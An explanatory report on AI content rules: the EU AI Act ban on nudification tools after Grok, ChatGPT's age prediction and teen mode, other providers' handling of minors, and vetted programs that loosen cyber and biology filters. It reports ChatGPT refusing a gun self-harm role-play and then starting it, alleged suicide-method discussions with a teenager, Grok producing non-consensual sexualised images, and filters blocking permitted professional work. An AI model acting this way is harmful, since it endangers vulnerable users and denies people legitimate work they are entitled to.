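The European Commission ordered X on January 8 to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. Later that month it opened a DSA investigation into Grok's place in X and the systems X uses to recommend posts. The investigation had produced no result when Tech Policy Press published *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*, which discusses plans for a new EU ban.

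The DSA applies to Grok mainly because Grok is built into X. In January, AI Forensics warned that the law did not cover Grok's own website and apps, so pressure on X could leave the same abilities available there. The paywall had roughly that result, and this helps explain why EU legislators also turned to the AI Act, which regulates AI systems directly.

### The EU ban on nudification

The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A July amendment to the AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), introduced it. The ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million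 or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face lower limits.

The ban can cover general image tools with weak filters, as well as apps advertised as nudifiers. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes two alternative conditions for providers. The ban applies if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. It also applies if the system's design makes this a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people report.

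Grok as it worked in early January looks like a good example of the second condition. Its users got repeatable results from simple requests, and the company knew about the problem by the end of December. A paywall would probably be a poor defence, since the law requires safeguards that reliably prevent the images and a subscription only changes who can make them. But a regulator would have to judge Grok as it works now, because the ban wasn't in force during the surge.

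Many of the January pictures might not have fallen under the ban anyway. For images of adults, it covers "intimate parts" and sexually explicit activities, and a picture of a woman whom Grok has put in an ordinary bikini may show neither. AI Forensics had warned about this kind of gap, arguing that bikini edits, or edits that remove a Muslim woman's hijab, can do serious harm without being sexually explicit. A broader ban would have protected more people, but it would have been harder to apply without blocking harmless edits of holiday photos.

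The law exempts edits that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts or alter the sexual activity shown. Brightening an existing nude photograph therefore isn't a banned manipulation, even if the person in it never agreed to the edit. Sharing the image can still be illegal under other laws.

The ban applies to users only if they use a system to make such material. The AI Act's rules for users also generally exclude purely personal, non-professional activity, so someone who uses AI at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate would more likely be prosecuted under national criminal law. The company that supplied the tool could face the EU fine.

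Britain has created criminal offences covering tools that create or share fake intimate images. On October 15, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the new offences.

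## Different rules by age

Paying rarely changes what a chatbot will write, but being under 18 often does. OpenAI gives teenagers a more restricted ChatGPT, and Anthropic doesn't allow them to have Claude accounts. Anyone can type a false date of birth, so providers use two other methods to check users' ages. Age prediction estimates from an account's behaviour whether the user is under 18. In age verification, the user provides evidence, such as a selfie or a passport.

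### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI set out its plan in *Building towards age prediction* (September 2025). Chief executive Sam Altman wrote the same day that the company would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, according to Axios' *OpenAI is building a ChatGPT for teens* (2025). The age prediction system launched on ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, 2026.

Users who say they are 13 to 17 go straight into the teen version. For everyone else, a model checks for signs that the stated age is wrong. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists these signals: how long the account has existed, the hours when its user is active, usage patterns over time and the stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much each signal counts. Predictions can change, so an account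 can move into the teen version after years in the adult one.

OpenAI says its system defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure about a user's age or has too little information. ChatGPT then reduces graphic violence and gore, risky viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting or body shaming, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. The January announcement also listed depictions of self-harm.

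Suppose the novelist writes about her siege late at night on a new account, and the system decides she may be a teenager. Her account stays active, but ChatGPT may tone down the prisoner's death. If she had been using the adult version, she gets an email and a prompt to verify her age. She can verify it in her account settings through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If it asks for both, it compares the selfie with the photo on the ID. She can cover the ID number before uploading the document.

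Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days of the check. OpenAI never receives either, but it receives a date of birth or an age estimate, which it stores under its privacy policy. The help page gives no deletion date for the birth date or estimate. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

In January, OpenAI promised that adults wrongly treated as minors would "always" have a fast, simple way to get the adult version. On its help page, OpenAI now guarantees this only to adults whom an updated age prediction has moved out of the adult version. Others have to check whether age verification is available for their account.

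### How often the estimate is wrong

OpenAI hasn't published how often its system mistakes minors for adults or adults for minors. The most specific figure comes from The Wall Street Journal. At one point before the launch of a planned "adult mode", the system was mistaking minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Around 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Other reports put the error rate at about 10% but don't make clear which kind of mistake they mean.

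No comparable figure exists for adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers, but an example shows why even a low rate matters. Suppose ChatGPT has 1 billion weekly users, 100 million minors and 900 million adults, and the system correctly places 88% of the minors, or 88 million.

| Share of adults misplaced | Adults in the teen version | Adults as a share of everyone there |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 9% |
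| 5% | 45 million | 34% |
| 12% | 108 million | 55% |

If the system misclassified 12% of adults and 12% of teens, most people in the teen version would be adults, because ChatGPT has far more adult users. The actual number of misplaced adults should be lower because some will verify their age and leave the teen version, but defaulting to that version in doubtful cases raises it.

ChatGPT's age prediction has mistaken some adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adult subscribers soon after the launch. YouTube's age-prediction system also wrongly caught "countless" adult accounts, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). Complaints can't establish an error rate, however, and a misclassified adult who never asks for anything restricted may not care.

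The best outside test looked for the opposite mistake, treating a teenager as an adult. *ChatGPT for Teens* describes how testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They eventually told ChatGPT that they were 13. It acknowledged this, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

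The test covers only a few new accounts, and the system may need more than a week of history, but the result is still poor. If OpenAI really defaulted to the teen version whenever it had too little information, a week-old account whose user claims to be 13 should have been an easy case. OpenAI could ask such a user to verify their age, but it shouldn't switch the account automatically, because the user might be a novelist writing in a 13-year-old's voice.

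The mismatch also shows why a model's ability to recognise a child is only part of the problem. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about voice, which matters because young children tend to talk to AI instead of typing. The researchers played recordings of children under 13 to three AI models. The models placed the speaker over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their responses, and every model that answered placed some children aged 5 to 11 over 18. Another model refused nearly every question about age after its provider replaced it with a newer version. The researchers therefore argue that claims about age checks should be tested on the whole system, not only on the model inside it. The Institute's test of ChatGPT covered the whole system.

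### What teenagers get

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI turned its restrictions for teenagers into a named product, ChatGPT for Teens, which uses the same app with different settings, filters and instructions (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It reminds them to take breaks and steers them towards working through their homework. Parents who link an account can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and get alerts about possible suicide risk, self-harm, violence or eating disorders, but they can't read the conversations.

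The Institute had already tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play in both rounds. It was less consistent with violent role-play. In one case, it said it wouldn't act out a scene with someone threatening to harm themselves with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence.

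The results for teenagers in crisis were mixed. Psychiatrists had identified 201 prompts that called for a hotline, a professional or another medical resource. The share of answers that offered at least one of these fell slightly, from 77% to 74%, and the share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Answers that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings didn't necessarily cause these changes.

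Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts for up to an hour, but no parental alert arrived. OpenAI told the Institute that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That delay explains some of the failures, but the Institute says some of its accounts had been linked for longer.

The testers also detected no difference between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. A single teen version is simpler to run but is likely to be too strict for a 17-year-old writing a war story or too loose for a 13-year-old.

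### The adult mode that never launched

OpenAI's age checks were also supposed to give adults more freedom. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, under the slogan "treat adult users like adults". He replied to critics that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The feature would have covered only text, and an OpenAI spokesperson described it as smut rather than pornography.

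OpenAI first moved the launch of ChatGPT's "adult mode" to early 2026. In March it postponed the launch again, saying that work on intelligence, personality and personalisation mattered to more users, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

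The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons for OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to reverse this safely. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. Some employees doubted that the project fitted the company's mission. Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". They had also seen what happened with Grok, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

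OpenAI's eight-member council on wellbeing and AI reportedly opposed the plan unanimously. It warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to get access. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

Age prediction was probably not the decisive problem, because OpenAI could have required a document check for erotica alone. That would have kept out most of the minors whom the prediction missed, without requiring documents from adults who didn't want erotica. Many adults would have disliked having a record that linked their identity check to an interest in sexual content. An identity check also wouldn't have addressed the council's concern about dependence or the investors' concern about reputation.

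ChatGPT's option for adult content had no launch date in September 2026 and OpenAI was still considering it, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Adults are therefore subject to the age checks but don't have the main freedom OpenAI promised in return.

### How other providers treat minors

Anthropic has no teen version of Claude. Users confirm that they are 18 or over when they sign up, and Anthropic disables an account if it finds signs that the user is a minor. Anthropic announced this in December 2025, according to Gizmodo. To get the account back, the user has to pass an age check by Yoti, an outside company. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* lists three ways to do this: a selfie from which Yoti's software estimates the user's age, a photo of an identity document, or proof of age from Yoti's own app. Yoti deletes the material immediately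 after the check. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail, which is less than OpenAI gets from Persona.

In some US states, Claude's mobile app also receives age information from Apple's or Google's app store. Users the store lists as under 18 can't sign in to the app. Anthropic can't correct errors in this information, so its *Minimum age requirement access restriction* directs users to Apple or Google. An adult whose parent set the wrong age on a family account years ago may need that parent's help to fix it.

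Anthropic bans minors from its own Claude app but lets API customers offer products to them if they add safeguards such as age verification, content filters and monitoring. A 15-year-old can therefore use Claude through a homework app that has these safeguards.

Google goes furthest in admitting children, with one version of Gemini for under-13s, whose parents manage their accounts, and another with protections for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists both as high risk and Meta AI as an unacceptable risk. These ratings predate the Institute's latest ChatGPT test, and the products may have changed since. Google also estimates users' ages on YouTube and applies teen protections to those it estimates are teenagers, regardless of the birth date on the account.

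Since the Reuters report on sensual chats with children, Meta has focused on its AI characters, which have invented personalities. In October 2025 it announced controls that would let parents block these characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to them until a new version was ready, but would keep its general assistant available.

Character.AI made the sharpest change in October 2025, when it was facing lawsuits from bereaved families and announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. That April, Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) had called for keeping everyone under 18 off such services. Character.AI kept other features for them, such as making stories and videos with characters. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because the main danger the families described was a long, intimate relationship with a character,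 not fiction itself.

### The laws behind the checks

Most services set their minimum age at 13 because of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Since 2000, this US law has required services to get parental consent before collecting personal data from younger children. The newer laws focus more on how chatbots affect teenagers.

| Date | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Utah's app store law, the first of its kind | Makes app stores check ages and share the result with developers |
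| July 2025 | Children's duties under the UK's Online Safety Act | Make services within the law protect children from harmful content, with strong age checks for pornography |
| September 11, 2025 | US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Asks companies how their companion chatbots affect minors |
| October 2025 | GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate | Would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification |
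| January 1, 2026 | California's SB 243 | Sets safety duties for companion chatbots, with extra ones for minors |

California's law imposes extra duties on a company that knows a user is a minor. At least every three hours, the company must remind the user that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. The law doesn't itself require age checks, which gives companies an incentive not to check, since they may then know of fewer minors.

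Some features of ChatGPT for Teens closely resemble what these duties require, but they don't always work. The Institute's testers saw only two break reminders in almost 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They got none in three-hour sessions split across several chats.

Lawsuits have probably done as much as legislation to bring about age-based rules. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him more than 200 times. OpenAI announced its age-prediction plan the following month. By October 2026, the company faced at least a dozen lawsuits over delusions, self-harm or suicide (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe*).

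### The dispute over age checks

Supporters of age checks argue that the checks help adults as well as children. A provider that can't tell the two apart has to give everyone the same product, and after a teenager's death it is likely to choose a strict one. The failure of adult mode weakens this argument, but a novelist can still ask ChatGPT for a bloody siege scene partly because OpenAI can apply its ban on gore to teenagers alone.

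Privacy is the most common objection. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," one Reddit user wrote in a comment that TechRadar quoted. OpenAI replies that nobody has to verify their age to keep using the teen version, and that it never sees the selfie. This is a reasonable answer about the selfie, but age prediction also analyses the habits and topics of adults who never get a notice. Users can object by email or, where verification is available, end the predictions by proving their age, which requires sharing other personal information.

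Smaller companies may handle age-check data less carefully. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) warned that age-check laws could give them valuable data for targeting advertisements, and noted that Character.AI's privacy terms allowed it to share data with advertising partners. The best response is to regulate the checks. A law could require prompt deletion, ban any other use of the data and let the provider receive only a yes or no on whether the user is old enough, as Anthropic already does.

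Age checks can also exclude adults who have no passport or driving licence, or who can't complete a selfie. In *Help with age verification*, a thread on a forum for blind users of Apple products, Seamus (2026) describes difficulty positioning their face for Claude's check, even though the rest of Yoti's app was accessible. Providers say they offer alternatives, and OpenAI lets people who can't take a selfie use a document instead. This doesn't help someone who also has no document, and in Italy Persona may ask for both a document and a selfie. A provider could let these users prove their age to its support staff with other evidence.

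The harm from a mistaken age estimate depends on what the provider does with it. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026), which presents a method for identifying minors from their conversations, warns against taking serious automated action based on the method's output alone. It recommends human review of borderline cases and a way to correct mistakes. OpenAI's approach fits this advice better than Anthropic's. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a minor temporarily loses access to some content, while an adult whom Anthropic mistakes for one loses access to the whole account until they pass a check. Anthropic could argue that it has no safer version to move people into, but it chose not to offer one.

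Blocking also gives teenagers more reason to lie. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) distinguishes services that give minors safer defaults from those that block them, and suggests that minors may have less incentive to get around the defaults if these don't spoil the experience. This is a problem for Fowler's proposal that OpenAI restrict ChatGPT to adults until its protections work. An unreliable alert can give parents false confidence, as Fowler says, but a 15-year-old who now gives an honest birth date gets at least some protection. Under an adults-only rule, the same teenager could claim to be 19 and, judging by the Institute's test, might stay in the adult version for at least a week.

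## Looser filters for verified professionals

When someone reports a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital's security team needs to know whether it is dangerous. The team can test this by writing and running an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. A criminal planning to attack the hospital would ask a chatbot for the same code.

Biologists have a similar problem. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines also have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against.

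A filter can't reliably separate these uses, because they differ in who is asking and why, and anyone can claim to have permission. Verifying someone's identity changes the odds that they are a criminal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 20 unverified people who ask for a working exploit are criminals, but only 1 in 2,000 verified professionals are. Blocking every such request would then stop 19 honest people for each criminal in the unverified group, and 1,999 for each criminal in the verified group. This is the basic argument for giving strangers a strict filter and verified professionals a looser one.

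### One model under two names

Anthropic sells the same model with either strict or looser filters. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 9, 2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so the company can offer it widely. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has the looser filters. Developers pay the same price for both.

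Fable users can ask about these subjects, but weaker models answer many of the questions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. The loss is small across the whole test but could be large for a virologist. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

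Verified professionals can also get looser filters on Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. On protein design, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. Because the scores are close, much of the benefit of approval probably comes from the looser filter rather than the stronger model.

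Access to Mythos was much narrower at first. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations and expanded to roughly 200. By then, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking abilities, and that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge.

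### How security professionals apply to Anthropic

The main route is the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October 6 (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Two cover penetration testing, or trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
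| Work it unlocks | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing critical systems such as power grids; research on the most severe techniques |
| Evidence | Identity or business check; description of the work | Also proof of relevant experience, such as testing certificates | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of what Red Team Access doesn't allow |
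| Approved users | No default limit, but an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Anyone with a paid personal plan can apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos. Individuals can therefore qualify, although Anthropic's November announcement mentions only organisations. Applicants must describe their security work and provide a passport, driving licence or other official photo ID, and they may have to take a live selfie. Pro subscribers need extra usage credits to use Mythos.

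Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that they meet security standards. For Defense Access, these include using multi-factor login and replacing, at least every seven days, the keys that software uses to reach Claude. From December 15, Anthropic will require logins that resist phishing and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

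Even for approved security professionals, every tier forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. In a September email to a customer, Anthropic (2026) said that ransomware development stays blocked whatever the user's status. The biology filters also stay in place.

By default, approval covers work on the applicant's own systems and independent research for bug bounties, which are rewards companies pay for reporting flaws. A firm that tests clients' systems needs a second approval. Under Anthropic's "managed service" option, the firm's staff must run the model and review the results before the client sees them.

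Anthropic monitors approved users more closely in return. It normally stores Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days, and by default the program requires human review of automated safety flags. Some organisations are exempt from storage. If a security team isn't exempt, another company's servers may hold descriptions of flaws the team hasn't fixed yet.

Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Anthropic's instructions don't describe an appeal process. Applicants who qualify only for a lower tier than they requested get that tier while the review continues. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

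Unlike other users, approved users can submit a form to report a suspected false positive, and Anthropic says its team will review the specific block.

### Biologists and exceptions to the rules

Anthropic's separate Life Sciences Verification Program offers biologists Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology filters. It is unclear whether a biologist with only a personal subscription can qualify, since Anthropic describes Mythos as available to "vetted organizations". Anthropic also told applicants for its rare disease research grants, which closed to applications on August 2, that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for an exemption.

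Verification changes the filter, but the usage policy still applies in full to approved security professionals. The policy must already allow an authorised penetration test, so the program mainly stops the filter from blocking permitted work. An exception to the policy, by contrast, permits something the rules otherwise forbid. Anthropic covers such exceptions in a separate help article. It introduced them in 2024 for selected government agencies, to allow work such as foreign intelligence analysis, and kept the bans on designing weapons and on censorship. An ordinary subscriber is unlikely to get one.

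None of these programs is meant for writers, so if the novelist switches from writing about sieges to writing a thriller about hackers, she will have the same filters as any other subscriber.

### OpenAI's Daybreak program

OpenAI's equivalent for security work, Daybreak, launched in May 2026 and gained two tiers in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red also covers penetration tests and writing exploits, but only organisations can apply for it.

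Individuals must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. They go through an identity check that includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. This makes an account much harder to steal, but OpenAI turns off password login and ordinary email recovery, so someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose the account.

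Organisations tell OpenAI what security work they do and what access they want. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona, which also handles ChatGPT's age checks, may then verify the business before OpenAI decides whether it is suitable.

Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on the more capable Astra models or the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. Red reduces refusals on all of these and adds access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. An independent researcher can therefore get looser filters on Anthropic's strongest model for security work but not on OpenAI's.

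Approval doesn't loosen the filters automatically. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, users switch Daybreak on before making a request. This is sensible because even trusted professionals need the looser filter only for some tasks. Members may not test systems without permission, resell their access or build it into products for customers. OpenAI's other safeguards still apply, and approval doesn't exempt anyone from data storage.

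The verification system may offer a rejected applicant another attempt, but OpenAI says that Support can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. The program is unavailable in some regions.

After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed Blue access from the affected individuals, apologised and told them to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. Reapplying is a poor remedy for people who lost their access through the company's error. OpenAI could at least have reviewed their applications first and explained any rejection.

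### Does vetting work, and for whom?

Vetting can help a professional quickly. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked their work one morning and Anthropic approved them for the program that afternoon. The researcher found this reasonable, since the system had no information about who they were until they applied. But this is one account by someone who was approved, and people who weren't might see it differently.

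Neither company's program pages give the number of applications, approvals or rejections. Anthropic says only that high demand is slowing its Red Team reviews. It also warns that approved users may still be blocked when doing permitted work, but doesn't say how often. The figure of about 200 Glasswing partners doesn't show how many other organisations wanted to join.

Small organisations have good reason to worry about the rules for offensive work. Anthropic will consider a testing firm based on one recent credit in the firm's own name in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. This is a fair test of skill and doesn't require a famous client. A small firm without such a credit or an equivalent accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two certified testers, and proof of recent work. A skilled freelancer could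 easily fail to meet these requirements, and a personal subscription doesn't give access to this tier.

Some defenders can get financial help, though it doesn't solve the problem of a missing certificate. Nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organisations can ask for subsidised access through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security.

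The legal risk may also discourage small applicants. Under August 2026 terms for its trusted access program, OpenAI requires most customers to cover other people's claims if anyone uses their approved credentials in breach of those terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. A bank can insure itself against this, but a three-person nonprofit may reasonably decide that the access isn't worth the risk.

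OpenAI has reason to guard against account theft, since a stolen account with looser filters is more useful to a criminal than an ordinary one. Security keys and short-lived credentials make theft harder, but they don't stop an employee who passes every check and then misuses the access. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Knowing a member's name helps only if someone notices the misuse and acts on it, as X's experience with paying Grok users showed. Storing and reviewing prompts is therefore an important condition of access, even though it reduces privacy.

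The fairest criticism is about who makes the decisions. Anthropic at least publishes lists of the evidence applicants should collect. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a vague criterion that probably favours well-known people and companies. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. That may make sense for tests of American power grids, but it could put off a foreign operator that doesn't want Washington to know where its systems are weak.

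Outsiders also have few ways to check whether a model is dangerous enough to justify these restrictions. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside reviewers access for several other risks. The review favors independent verification partly because Anthropic's own assessment relied largely on subjective evidence. If Anthropic misjudges the danger, it could shut out legitimate researchers for little benefit or make its vetting too lax.

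A provider can avoid some of these problems by restricting the tool instead of the person. In August, Anthropic let customers on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and suggests patches, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A tool like this gives users less opportunity to attack someone else's systems, so the provider needs to know less about its users. Offering it on cheaper plans to customers who prove they control the code would help small organisations that can't meet the requirements for wider access.
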